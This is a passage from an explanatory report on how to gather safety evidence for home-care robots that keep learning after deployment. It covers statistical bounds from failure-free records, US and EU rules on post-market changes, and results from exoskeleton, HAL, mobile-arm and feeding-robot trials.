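Combining a policy, a filter and a checked plan gives less protection than it seems to if all three depend on the same camera. When a blanket hides Mrs Barrow's elbow, the policy may direct the arm to the wrong place, the filter may measure the distance to the wrong place, and the plan may record no problem. Touch sensors along the robot's arms could detect the hidden elbow. Miller and colleagues consider such sensing essential for future versions of their system.

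## Robots that go on learning where they are used

Each test described so far covered one fixed version of a controller. Suppose Mrs Barrow's robot passes its tests in March and its policy changes in April. The new policy may be better or worse, and her nurse cannot tell which from the March results alone.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the robot completes n transfers without a failure. If every transfer has the same chance p of failing, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5% of the time:

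(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a robot completes n transfers without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate per transfer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 28 transfers a week, a week without a failure gives a bound of 3/28, or about 11%. If the policy changes every week and each version must be judged on its own record alone, the bound never falls below that.

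| How often the policy changes | Transfers on one version | Upper bound after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 28 | 11% |
| Every month | 122 | 2.5% |
| Every year | 1,460 | 0.2% |
| Every ten years | 14,600 | 0.02% |

In every row, the bound still allows about three failures over another period of the same length.

Pooling records from many homes helps, but less than it seems to. A hundred robots running the same version make 2,800 transfers a week, which lowers the bound to about 0.1%, but that is an average over a hundred people. If only four of them are as frail as Mrs Barrow, 112 of the transfers involved someone like her, and the bound for those four is 2.7%.

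The formula also holds only if transfers are independent and someone notices every failure. Mrs Barrow's transfers all take place in one room, mostly with the same few carers, so a hundred of them cover less variety than a hundred independent transfers would. A bruise on an arm without feeling may go unnoticed and never be recorded.

### Evidence that survives an update

Evidence that a safety filter works can remain valid when the robot's policy changes, provided the filter stays the same. If engineers have shown that the filter keeps the squeezing force below 40 N whatever the policy commands, that result still applies after the policy changes. If they tested the filter only with the March policy, the result may not apply to the April policy, which might make the robot approach the person faster than it did in the tests.

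Another option is to confine changes to ranges that the maker can test beforehand, as FEAST does. This testing is difficult because ten settings with two values each give 1,024 combinations, and the worst value of a continuous setting, such as a waiting time, may lie in the middle of its range.

*Regression tests* are a fixed set of trials that engineers repeat on every new version. To support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, each version needs 3,000 trials without a failure. A simulator can run these quickly, but running them on a mannequin would take 250 hours at five minutes each. Developers who see the same tests every month may end up tuning the policy to pass them, so some tests should stay hidden from them.

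Engineers can also measure how much an update changes the robot's behavior by feeding recordings of past transfers to the old and new policies and comparing the commands. If the policies act alike in all but a fraction q of transfers, the new failure rate is at most the old rate plus q, since any extra failures must come from transfers that the robot now handles differently. Suppose a year without failures has put the old policy's failure rate below 0.2%, and the new policy matches the old one on all of 300 varied recordings, which puts q below 1%. The new bound is 1.2%, far better than 11%. It holds with at least 90% confidence because it combines two 95% bounds. But each update adds its own q, so after ten such updates the bound would be back above 10%.

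The most ambitious option is a proof that covers every permitted update. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) discusses an earlier proposal for "just-in-time certification". Engineers write the safety requirements in a form that software can check, then use them to derive a monitor that blocks any violation while the robot works. The monitor has to check only what the robot is currently doing, rather than the huge number of ways it might behave. This works for requirements that engineers can express precisely and that sensors can measure, such as "squeeze with less than 40 N". It does not work for "don't tear the patient's skin" if nobody has measured what skin like that patient's can bear.

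Eder and colleagues wrote about factory robots that learn from their co-workers. They pointed out that the draft of ISO/TS 15066 required the robot, the workplace and the task to be in finished form for risk assessment, which conflicts with teaching a robot new tasks as the need arises. They concluded that both the learning process and each newly learned task need assurance.

### Teaching by people who are not engineers

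A robot that learns from a safe demonstration may still move unsafely. Eder and colleagues cite a robot that learned to swing up a pendulum by watching a person. Its hand moved quite differently from the person's because the two hands were built differently and gripped the pendulum differently. If a daughter shows a care robot how she supports her mother's weak arm, the robot may bring the arm to the same position by a path that pulls on the shoulder.

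One remedy is for the teacher to move the robot's arm through the task. In *Teaching the Teacher*, Moorman, Luebbers and colleagues had 48 people with an average age of 26 teach a robot arm this way to set a table and mix potting soil. Everyone could replay what the robot had learned. Some also had an augmented-reality headset that showed a simulated robot performing the movement, some had advice from a language model on how to divide the task into skills and how well they had demonstrated each one, and some had both. The researchers scored the share of steps that the robot completed.

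| Help for the teacher | Tasks as taught | New tasks using the same skills | Taught tasks with objects moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay only | 33.3% | 18.4% | 6.3% |
| Replay and headset | 42.8% | 27.8% | 25.1% |
| Replay and language model | 46.2% | 31.9% | 15.6% |
| All three | 66.1% | 57.1% | 43.5% |

The last column matters most for a home. With replay alone, the robot completed about one step in 16 after the objects were moved. If a cleaner pushes Mrs Barrow's wheelchair to the other side of the bed, a robot could similarly fail at a task it had learned and could do the day before.

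People who teach a robot also need to know when it hasn't learned what they taught. Moorman and colleagues asked participants how well they expected the robot to do and compared their answers with its score. People with all three kinds of help predicted more accurately than people with replay alone, overall and on the unfamiliar tasks, but there was no significant difference on the tasks they had taught directly. People who replayed the robot's movements more often tended to trust it less, which may be a sensible response to seeing it fail.

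These participants were young adults, and the researchers did not recruit them as carers. For a follow-up study, described in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment*, Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues (2026) plan to recruit people who care for older adults, including nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbours, none with a background in robotics or computer science. Participants will teach a pair of robot arms in a home built for research. One group will make three visits, starting with a training session in which they compare their own attempts with an expert's. The other group will skip that visit. In the final visit, participants will choose their own tasks. The researchers will again compare predicted with actual performance, but they published the plan before recruiting anyone, so there are no results yet.

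The planned tasks are household chores, such as stacking plastic containers. *Train your robot in AR* kept people even further from the machine by having them teach a holographic robot in a virtual kitchen. The researchers note that little work has explored continual learning in repeated, unscripted settings.

Trial-and-error learning is even harder to use in a bedroom because, as Eder and colleagues note, the robot has to try undesirable actions to learn that they are undesirable. The fleets that learned in use could drop a few groceries without doing much harm, but a robot that dropped Mrs Barrow while learning could seriously injure her.

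### Personalised feeding at home

The best evidence of robots changing on site, with people who need their help, comes from feeding robots. Jenamani and colleagues tested FEAST, a robotic feeding system, in two homes over five days in January 2025. One user had multiple sclerosis, and the other had a spinal cord injury and could barely move their head and neck. After a practice meal, each ate three meals with the robot: one alone, one while watching television and one with other people.

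Besides changing settings, users could ask the robot to add extra steps to its routine, but only three kinds: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a move back to the resting position. The developers allowed that move only from positions they had tested. Even with these restrictions, FEAST could handle 36 of the 46 kinds of request that care recipients had raised in interviews, compared with 17 and 15 for two earlier research systems.

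The robot delivered food in 70 of 76 attempts. The researchers had to intervene 18 times over the six meals, mostly because of a damaged marker on the mug and a network fault. If none of the 76 attempts caused harm, the upper bound on the risk of harm would still be about 4% per bite, even with all the different settings counted as one version.

Checking changes against a permitted range does not catch every mistake. The user with multiple sclerosis asked to signal the end of a sip by pressing a button, but the language model also applied the change to the fork and the face wipe. Each of these settings was permitted, so the safety check accepted them. The user found the error by asking the system how it was set up, and corrected it after several attempts. However, a language model also writes those answers, and Jenamani and colleagues acknowledge that they can be wrong too.

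Preventing the robot from adapting to its users would also have caused problems. Its standard nod detector registered one user's lean towards the cup as a nod, so the arm moved away too soon. Switching to a button solved this. The other user often talked during meals and taught the robot to wait for a mouth held open, so that talking would not bring the fork forward.

Both users helped to develop FEAST and are among the paper's authors, but they often forgot which settings they had chosen. Mrs Barrow would have more trouble remembering. The researchers also entered the table height and the expected position of the user's head for each new scene, because the safety checks relied on them. In ordinary use a carer would have to enter these values, and a wrong entry would weaken the checks even though the software had not changed.

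Older people have tried a simpler form of personalisation. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) describes VoicePilot, a speech interface built on a language model, which 11 older adults used to control an Obi feeding arm. The paper finds that no system yet combines individual customisation with social dining for a wide range of users.

A robot could instead use a policy that suits many people without on-site learning. *WAFFLE* used wearable sensors that detect chewing, talking and head movements to time the bites a robot offers. It tested this timing on an Obi arm with 15 people without motor impairments, then on a different arm in the homes of two people with impairments, and reports that the timing generalised across users and robots. Evidence gathered about such a frozen policy in one home would still apply in the next, although two people are too few to show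 that the policy works for most patients.

### The American plan for future changes

In the United States, a company normally needs new authorisation before it makes a significant change to a medical device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how a company can use such a plan to get certain changes to AI-enabled devices authorised in advance. Congress created the legal basis for these plans in 2022.

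In a plan, the company describes each intended change, sets out how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. FDA recommends that a plan include only a limited number of specific changes, each with a pass mark fixed beforehand. The test data should be independent of the training data, should generally come from different sites, and should represent the intended patients, including how severe their illness is.

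FDA will consider changes that software makes automatically and changes that differ between patients. The plan should explain which local conditions justify differences between patients. FDA also suggests "guardrails" that limit automatic updates, and recommends telling users what has changed and how the device now performs.

If a company departs from its plan, for instance by releasing a retrained model that missed its pass mark, the device generally becomes illegal to sell. The guidance is not binding, and FDA judges each plan by the risks of the device, so it might accept a plan for software that reads scans but not a similar plan for a robot that lifts people.

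### European rules on learning machines

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of product that need assessment by an outside body. One covers separately sold safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Another covers machinery with such safety systems built in, which is more likely to be the case for Mrs Barrow's robot.

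The need for outside assessment therefore depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function. If fixed electronics limit the robot's force and the learned policy only plans movements, this rule does not require an outside body to assess the policy. But if the policy is also the robot's only protection against trapping her weak arm, it performs a safety function, whatever the maker calls it.

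The meaning of "self-evolving" is also open to dispute. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the term covers most machine-learning components, even those that stopped learning before sale, because their behaviour evolved during training. On that reading, a frozen network that stops the lift when it detects a trapped arm would need outside assessment. The term more naturally describes a system that changes in use, and a testing company benefits from the broader reading. A cautious manufacturer might still adopt the broader reading, since a frozen network is just as hard to inspect as one that is still learning.

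Under the regulation, a change after sale is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will have to assess the risk.

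Under the EU's AI Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes to a learning system are not substantial if the provider set them out in advance and documented them in that assessment.

The EU changed how these two laws fit together in July 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) takes products under the Machinery Regulation out of the direct scope of the AI Act. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Commission is to write health and safety requirements for high-risk AI in machinery under the Machinery Regulation instead. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification therefore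 no longer applies directly to a non-medical lifting robot.

The EU's AI Act can apply to a medical robot. AI safety components in products covered by other EU product laws must comply from 2 August 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*. This could change, because the Commission may limit the AI Act where a product law already has similar requirements, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

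### Three updates to Mrs Barrow's robot

Suppose Mrs Barrow's nurse sets the robot to lift at half speed, her daughter teaches it to roll Mrs Barrow onto her side for washing, and the maker retrains its policy every month on data from 500 homes. The table shows how each set of rules would probably treat these changes.

| Update | US change control plan | EU Machinery Regulation | EU AI Act, for a medical robot |
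|---|---|---|---|
| Slower lift | Not needed if the authorised device already includes this speed | Not substantial if the maker planned for it | Not substantial if the original assessment covered it |
| Task taught by the daughter | Hard to include, since the plan must describe specific changes within the intended use | Substantial only if unplanned and if the new risk requires the listed kinds of protection | Probably substantial if it adds a purpose that nobody assessed |
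| Monthly retraining | Can be included, with tests and pass marks for each version | Planned, so not substantial; outside assessment if the learned part performs a safety function | Not substantial if planned and documented in the original assessment |

The slower lift is legally the simplest change, but it isn't automatically safer. It doubles how long Mrs Barrow's weight presses her skin against the robot's arms, and the battery has to hold her up for longer. The maker needs to have tested the slow setting with a full load.

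The daughter's lesson is the least predictable. Rolling someone over in bed could push them off the far side, a hazard that the original analysis of bed-to-wheelchair transfers need not have considered. If the best protection is a carer standing on that side of the bed, the lesson requires no new guard and no extra strength in the machine, so it may not count as a substantial modification under the European machinery definition. A sensible maker would restrict teaching to variations on assessed tasks and have the robot rehearse each lesson on a weighted dummy.

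Monthly retraining suits the American plan best, because the maker can repeat the same tests on every version. Data from use in homes comes too late to help much. Five hundred homes produce about 61,000 transfers a month, enough to show that the average failure rate is below one in 20,000 if none fails, but by then the next version is due. Releasing each version to a few closely supervised homes first would at least keep a bad update from reaching all 500 at once.

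### Freezing the safety functions or certifying the learning

Some designers would freeze the safety functions and let everything else learn. Mrs Barrow's robot would keep the same force limit, reserve power for lowering her, and seat and brake checks, while its policy improved within those constraints. The great advantage is that evidence about the safety functions would accumulate even as the policy changed. After five years, about 7,300 transfers would count towards the reliability of the same force limit.

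A new version can still cause harm while staying within every limit, for example by dragging its arm further under the person's hips. The designers could add a limit on shear, but they would not know what value to fix it at.

Others would certify the process by which the maker collects data and trains, tests, releases and withdraws each version. The American plan is the closest existing example. A statistical argument supports this approach. Suppose the policy has changed every week for ten years and none of the 520 versions has caused a failure. Each version has made only 28 transfers, but the combined record of all 520 is evidence about the process that produced them. If the next version comes from the same process, the chance that it causes a failure during its week of use is at most about 3/520, or 0.6%.

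The argument holds only if the next version resembles the previous 520. A new training method, a different data supplier or a larger network could break that resemblance. The argument also needs years of good results before it becomes convincing, and patients bear the risk in the meantime.

The case for freezing is stronger for dangers such as dropping someone, because engineers can specify and test the protection directly. Process certification makes more sense for the quality of movement, where useful limits are hard to write down. A maker can do both, and the American and European rules would allow it.

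### When the patient changes and the robot does not

Now suppose nobody updates the robot. In June, Mrs Barrow starts taking steroid tablets that thin her skin further, and in July a second stroke leaves her unable to sit upright.

The frozen safety functions keep working exactly as tested, but a 40 N limit that was gentle enough for a patient in May could tear her skin in July. The maker could let the robot tighten its own limits but never loosen them. That would work for some limits, but if the robot lowers its grip limit too far, it could drop her. Each limit therefore needs a tested minimum as well as a maximum, and a nurse has to decide which setting between them suits the patient now.

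A learning robot might adapt to Mrs Barrow's decline. One person Jenamani and colleagues interviewed wanted to "keep updating the robot with the progression of the disease". But as Mrs Barrow loses feeling in her arm, she will complain less, and a policy that learns from complaints may start to grip harder. Retraining on data from many homes could hide this problem, because the average result can improve while results for a few very frail people get worse.

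Her decline does not by itself trigger the legal rules on modification, because they cover changes to the product and nobody has changed it. An American plan could cover her decline if the maker anticipated it. FDA's provision for individual changes would let a plan specify, for instance, that when a nurse records new weakness, the robot switches to slower, better-supported settings that the maker has already tested on people who cannot sit up.

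Her clean record also loses much of its value, because the roughly 700 successful transfers from the first half of the year took place when she could still sit upright. When she comes home from hospital in July, the count starts again at zero, and after the first clean week the upper bound is 11%, as it would be for a new policy. Until the record is longer, a carer should stand within reach at every transfer, even though the same robot lifted her safely in May.

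## Clinical trials and trials in homes and care facilities

People who need help with moving get hurt even without a robot. To account for this, researchers running a controlled trial give the robot to some patients and ordinary care to others, then record adverse events in both groups. They have run several such trials of powered exoskeletons. Home studies of robot arms are much smaller, often with one or two users over about a week.

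### Walking at home in an exoskeleton

Between 2016 and 2021, 15 spinal injury centres run by the US veterans' health service tested whether an exoskeleton improved the lives of people with paralysis. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis* (Spungen, Dematt and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 161 veterans with a median age of 47. The trial randomly assigned 78 of them to use a ReWalk exoskeleton at home for four months alongside their wheelchair, and the other 83 to use only their wheelchair.

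Every participant had five practice sessions and passed a basic skills test before randomization. The exoskeleton group then had up to 30 more sessions and had to pass an advanced test with a companion before taking the device home. The companion took part because the FDA requires a trained companion to accompany anyone who uses the device at home.

The exoskeleton made no measurable difference to the main outcomes. Mental health improved by the target amount in 12 of the 78 people with the exoskeleton (15%) and 14 of the 83 without it (17%). For physical health, the figure was about 13% in each group. People with the exoskeleton were more likely to say that their condition had improved, but they knew which group they were in.

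One likely reason is that people hardly used it. They averaged 86 minutes a week for about eight weeks, or roughly 11 hours each in four months. The most common reason for not using it, given in 44% of the 403 instances participants reported, was that no companion was available. In a shorter study, *Exoskeleton home and community use in people with complete spinal cord injury* (van Dijsseldonk, van Nes and colleagues, 2020), 14 people used a ReWalk on a median of 9 days out of 16.

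The exoskeleton was linked to two broken heel bones. Both fractures occurred without a fall, when people first stood up and took steps in the device. X-rays suggested the bones might already have been cracked, so the researchers added foot X-rays to the screening and saw no more fractures related to the device. The article's main text gives no totals for falls or skin injuries.

Serious adverse events of any cause affected 12 people in the exoskeleton group and 14 in the other group. That is reassuring, but the groups were so small that, by a standard calculation, the true difference could range from 13 percentage points fewer people affected with the exoskeleton to 10 points more.

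The trial also recorded nine fractures unrelated to the exoskeleton, which happened during wheelchair falls, transfers and other activities. One person broke a thigh bone while moving from a wheelchair to a toilet. Comparing these nine fractures with the two related to the exoskeleton does not show that it is safer than a wheelchair, because people walked in it at home for only about 11 hours over four months. If a patient broke a bone in a trial of a lifting robot, researchers would need to know how often ordinary transfers break bones in similar patients to judge the robot fairly.

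Only 45 of the 78 people with the exoskeleton and 57 of the 83 without it completed the trial. Of the 59 who did not, 28 stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Four people left the exoskeleton group after serious adverse events, one of which was a heel fracture related to the device.

### Walking practice with a hoist

Unlike a ReWalk, the Japanese exoskeleton HAL uses electrodes on the skin to detect the faint electrical signals that muscles produce when the wearer tries to move. Motors at the hip and knee then add power to match. *Cybernic treatment with wearable cyborg Hybrid Assistive Limb (HAL) improves ambulatory function* (Nakajima, Sankai and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial at nine Japanese hospitals with 30 patients who had rare muscle-wasting diseases and could not walk ten metres unaided.

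Each patient was to have nine 40-minute walking sessions with HAL and nine without it, in random order. A hoist supported them in all sessions. The main outcome, the distance they could walk in two minutes, improved by about 10 percentage points more after the HAL sessions. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 19.5 points.

The main analysis covered 24 of the 30 patients. Of the other six, one chose to leave, one caught pneumonia, two were in a programme that the investigators judged too difficult for them, and two had no valid result on the walking test.

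The researchers attributed 19 adverse events in 14 patients to HAL, all of them mild. Seven affected the skin where electrodes or cuffs touched it: three rashes, two grazes, one patch of redness and one of peeling. Most of the others were muscle, joint or back pain. The trial required patients to have healthy skin where the electrodes went. The same cuffs might do more damage to someone with skin as thin as Mrs Barrow's.

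The list includes no fractures and one fall, which happened when the patient was not wearing HAL. The hoist was there to prevent falls, so the trial cannot show how often people would fall in HAL without a hoist. The paper's authors include HAL's inventor and someone from Cyberdyne, the company that makes HAL, but an independent evaluator analysed the main outcome.

Patients in another HAL trial had a condition closer to Mrs Barrow's. *Effects of Gait Treatment With a Single-Leg Hybrid Assistive Limb System* compared 12 people who wore HAL on their weak side soon after a stroke with 10 who had conventional walking practice. After nine 20-minute sessions, the HAL group had gained more independence in walking, and neither group had a serious adverse event. But the trial was not randomised, and the HAL patients were all at one university hospital while the others were elsewhere, so differences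 between hospitals could explain part of the result.

### How much a trial without serious harm proves

In Nakajima and colleagues' study, HAL caused no serious harm to the 30 patients, who had at most 270 sessions in total. By the 3/n rule, the 95% upper bound on the risk of serious harm is 3/270, or about 1.1% per session. At that rate, someone who used HAL every day would suffer about four serious injuries a year.

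The true risk is probably much lower, but the trial is too small to show it. The sessions were also not independent, because each patient contributed up to nine. Counting patients instead of sessions is more cautious and gives a bound of 3/30, or 10%, for a course of nine sessions.

Pooling studies slightly lowers the upper bound on the risk of serious harm. *Clinical application of the Hybrid Assistive Limb (HAL) for gait training*, a review of seven studies in which 107 people used HAL, found only temporary complaints such as irritated skin, pressure from the suit and soreness. If none of the 107 was seriously harmed, the bound falls to 2.8% per person. However, one of the seven studies did not explicitly report on adverse events, so the number of people known to have avoided serious harm may be smaller.

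A lifting robot that had completed 270 transfers without serious harm would have done the equivalent of 68 days of transfers for Mrs Barrow. The bound of 1.1% per transfer would still allow 16 serious injuries a year.

A trial large enough to be useful is feasible. To show that a lifting robot causes at most one serious injury in 10,000 transfers, which for Mrs Barrow would be one in about seven years, a trial would need 30,000 transfers without a serious injury. Twenty-one people with her routine would make that many in a year. If one serious injury occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n for n transfers, and the trial would need 33 people for a year instead. Both groups are far smaller than the 161 veterans in the exoskeleton trial. The researchers would also need a comparison group and would have to keep the same version of the robot for the whole year.

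The HAL trial suggests a way to run the early stages, in which a hoist sling left slightly loose around the patient could catch them if the robot let go. The researchers could then count the robot's failures without letting patients fall to the floor, although the sling might rub their skin or get in the way of the robot's arms.

### A mobile arm steered by its user

*Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026) notes that researchers have put relatively few robot arms into homes for repeated use. One of the best-documented cases is the week that Henry Evans, then 62, spent with a Stretch mobile robot in August 2023. A brainstem stroke had left him unable to speak and with almost no movement below the neck. In the study, reported in *Independence in the Home*, Padmanabha, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave him a motion sensor on a chin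 strap so he could steer the robot with his head and switch its mode by clicking a mouse button with his thumb.

Several tasks involved touching Evans, who used the robot to wipe his face, scratch an itch, eat from a soft spoon and rub lotion on his leg. Others were chores, such as opening the blinds and moving a can of drink. He completed 13 of the 17 assigned tasks without a researcher having to reset the robot or the room.

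Two of the four failures were minor. In one, the robot got stuck under the bed, and in the other, a blind cord slipped out of its gripper. In each of the other two, the robot came close to hitting Evans, he "became nervous and froze", and the task ended in an emergency stop. A researcher was there to help, but someone at home alone who freezes in fear cannot be relied on to stop the robot.

Evans himself spotted a related problem. He often clenched his hand during spasms, when coughing, or when the robot did something unexpected, and this held down the mouse button. At first, holding the button turned on a feature that helped the robot line up its gripper with an object. From the third day, it put the robot into an idle mode instead, so the same reflex stopped the robot. This suits Evans, but it would not protect someone whose hand goes limp.

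Other unwanted robot movements had causes he could not easily control. When his legs shook in the wheelchair, his head shook too and the sensor's readings drifted, which he could not tell until the robot moved. Spasms and looking around the room could also make the robot move. Padmanabha and colleagues suggest software that recognises such head movements and slows the robot near the body, but the version they tested did not have it.

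Evans repeated one task every day: moving a blanket, wiping his face and throwing away the tissue. With practice, his time fell by 47%, from about 16½ minutes to 9. The robot's controller did not learn from him, but the researchers changed the clicking patterns on the third and sixth days, so the week's results cover three versions of the controls.

### Feeding outside the laboratory

A feeding arm that does more of the work itself depends on its camera to find the mouth. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of one such arm with six people with motor impairments, aged 42 to 62, one of whom had helped design the arm. Each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room.

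The six participants ate 137 bites in total, and the researchers had to intervene 24 times, or about once every six bites. Fifteen of the interventions were physical, such as straightening the fork in the gripper or moving the plate, and nine involved the software. The number ranged from one to ten per meal. FEAST also needed help several times a meal. In everyday use, a carer would have to do these jobs.

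Five of the six people said they felt confident they would stay safe. Near the face, the arm stopped if the force on the fork passed 1 N, about the weight of a small apple. A separate program checked the sensors and emergency button 60 times a second, and the arm stopped if it went half a second without receiving an all-clear. Half a second is quite long near an eye, because a fork moving at 10 cm per second could travel 5 cm before this check took effect.

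The man who had helped with the design then used the arm at home for ten meals over five days. He was 43 and had a spinal cord injury high in the neck. Household conditions caused problems that had been less common on campus. Light from windows and lamps interfered with the face detector, and reflections on his forehead produced false detections until a carer put a cap on him. In some lighting he did not trust the arm to approach his face by itself, because he did not want the fork near his eyes. He steered it himself instead and found a starting position from which one button would bring the fork to his mouth.

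In six of the ten meals, the arm brought at least 80% of the bites to the user's mouth without anyone steering it. It kept approaching at eye level, whatever settings he tried. An occupational therapist judged that the robot had raised his independence at meals from "dependent" to "supervision", meaning a carer still had to be on standby.

This arm also learned on site, but only how to choose among seven ways of stabbing food with the fork, based on the results of earlier attempts. For each movement, the software estimated the chance of success from a picture of the food and added a bonus, which was larger the less experience it had of that movement with similar food. It would therefore choose a movement with a 60% chance and a bonus of 20 points over a more familiar one with a 70% chance and a bonus of 5, because the totals are 80 and 75.

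These experiments take place over the plate, so a wrong choice usually leads to nothing worse than dropped food. The robot did not use this kind of learning for its approach to the face.

None of the four main trials was designed primarily to measure how often robots hurt people, and researchers looked for harm more closely in some trials than in others.

| Trial | How it dealt with safety | What changed during the trial |
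|---|---|---|
| Spungen and colleagues | Recorded adverse events throughout, but set the number of participants by health outcomes | Foot X-rays added to screening; no learning controller described |
| Nakajima and colleagues | Safety was a stated aim; recorded adverse events and device errors | Staff tuned HAL to each wearer |
| Padmanabha and colleagues | Counted resets and asked about errors | Researchers changed the clicking patterns twice |
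| Nanavati and colleagues | Counted interventions and asked whether users felt safe | The arm learned which fork movement to use; the home user adjusted its positions |

The two robot-arm papers give no count of injuries in their main text, so a bruise or a scratched lip might have gone unrecorded. The HAL trial, by contrast, listed even patches of red skin.

### Who was left out

The veterans' trial excluded 210 of the 424 people screened. The most common reason was low bone density, which ruled out 64. Stiff joints or spasticity ruled out 39, an earlier fracture 21, and having no companion 15. Some people were excluded for more than one reason.

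The trial probably included some people with fragile bones, but not those with the most fragile bones. Doctors measure bone density with a T score, which compares a patient with healthy young adults, and a score of −2.5 or below counts as osteoporosis. The trial excluded people whose hip score was below −3.5, and it had a separate limit for the knee.

Other trials had different entry criteria. Nakajima and colleagues excluded people with severe osteoporosis, deformed joints, a strong tendency to bleed, or heart or lung failure that limited exercise. *The Effect of Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking on Spinal Cord Injury Bowel Function* describes a three-centre trial that accepted only people aged 18 to 65 who had not broken a leg in the past two years.

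| Trial | Age | Bones | What participants had to be able to do | Help required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spungen and colleagues | Median 47; no upper limit stated | No very low density or earlier leg fracture | Pass two skills tests to take the device home | Trained companion |
| Nakajima and colleagues | Average about 56; no upper limit stated | No severe osteoporosis | Move hips and knees well enough to control HAL | Hospital staff and a hoist |
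| Padmanabha and colleagues | One man of 62 | No criterion stated | Steer with the head and remember click patterns | Researchers |
| Nanavati and colleagues | 42 to 62 | No criterion stated | Choose food and control the arm through an app | Researchers |

The two exoskeleton articles do not list dementia among their main exclusions, but participants in all four trials had to give informed consent and learn to use a device. These requirements would have kept out many people with dementia.

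Few old people took part, even though the age limits were less restrictive than they might seem. Only five of the 24 patients in the main HAL analysis were 65 or over, and the oldest was 76. Three-quarters of the veterans were 56 or younger.

Leaving frail people out of an early trial is reasonable, because it protects them while researchers find the obvious faults. But the trial then measures injury rates in people who are harder to injure. A manufacturer that wanted to cite such results for someone like Mrs Barrow would need a further trial that gradually admitted people who are older or have thinner skin or weaker bones, with separate results for each group.

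Living alone could also exclude veterans from the trial, because they needed a companion to take part. Those who had a companion often left the exoskeleton unused when that person was busy. If a robot is safe only with a helper in the room, the evidence does not support using it to replace the helper.

### Humanoids now entering homes

The humanoids that companies are now sending into homes mostly do housework. In June 2026, a company in Wuhan announced that it would lend 100 of its SeeLight S1 robots to ordinary households for free, starting in the third quarter. China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) describes a promotional video of the robot making a bed, cooking eggs, cleaning a toilet and hanging out washing.

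Reporters saw a more modest demonstration in a model flat, where the robot took just under eight minutes to fetch bread, heat chicken wings in a microwave and serve them. China News Service's *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (2026) describes a wheeled, 1.67-metre machine with grippers for hands that could do seven household jobs by itself, and says that homes with older people, children or pets can apply for the free trial. The clinical trials included few older people. This trial invites them as residents of the home, but does not involve the robot lifting or washing them.

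A first batch of 100 robots had entered household testing by June, according to *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026). This batch appears to be separate from the 100 free places. The June reports contain no injury figures, breakdown rates or results from the homes, so they are evidence only of the company's plans and of what the robot can do in a demonstration.

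Two of the company's selling points would need close examination before the robot touched anyone. Ye Yun, the company's vice-president for research, told China Daily that the robot keeps working until the job is done, even when someone deliberately disturbs it. That is useful if a child moves a cup, but if Mrs Barrow pushed away an arm that was washing her, the robot should stop.

Ye also said that the robot "keeps learning through daily use", but he did not explain whether this meant improving its map of the home, storing preferences or retraining its policy. China News Service reports that after furniture is moved, the user tells the robot to learn its surroundings again, and it makes a new map within minutes. Someone with dementia might not remember to give this instruction.

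Companies elsewhere are also introducing robots faster than evidence about them is being published. 1X is selling Neo for housework. The two-armed prototype in Beijing and the humanoids Tianshu and Tianji are meant for tasks that involve touch, but a public demonstration and a product launch don't provide the counts of failures and injuries that a trial would.

The Wuhan trial could still produce useful safety data if the company records every collision, trip and fall involving a resident. If all 100 robots stayed for 90 days and nobody suffered a serious injury, the upper bound on the injury rate would be one serious injury in 3,000 robot-days, or about one in eight years for a single household. That bound would be useful for a robot that folds clothes in the same room as an older person, but it would not apply once the robot started trying to help that person out of bed.

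## Recorded injuries, malfunctions and near misses

During a trial, researchers look for injuries and know how much people used the robot. After a robot goes on sale, an injury enters the record only if someone notices it, connects it with the robot and reports it to the right organisation.

### How an injury gets recorded

The main American record of medical device incidents is MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), a public FDA database. According to *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots*, each report describes an incident in which a device may have contributed to a death or injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one if it happened again. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report these incidents, while health professionals, patients and consumers may report them voluntarily. *Safety of EndoAnchors in real-world use*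 states that most reports come from manufacturers and only about 5% from hospitals and clinics.

If a robot breaks a resident's hip in an American nursing home, the home must report the injury. If this happens in a private home, nobody there has to report it, so the manufacturer may only find out if someone such as a nurse or relative tells it. The manufacturer must then report the injury to the regulator.

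In the EU, makers of medical devices report serious incidents to national authorities, and the EU has set up a database, Eudamed, to collect these reports. Most makers must also write regular safety reports that survey public data on similar devices. BEUDAMED's *PSUR Report* (2026), an online tool for preparing these safety reports, names the US database MAUDE as the most important source to search. European safety reviews may therefore depend partly on incidents reported in the US.

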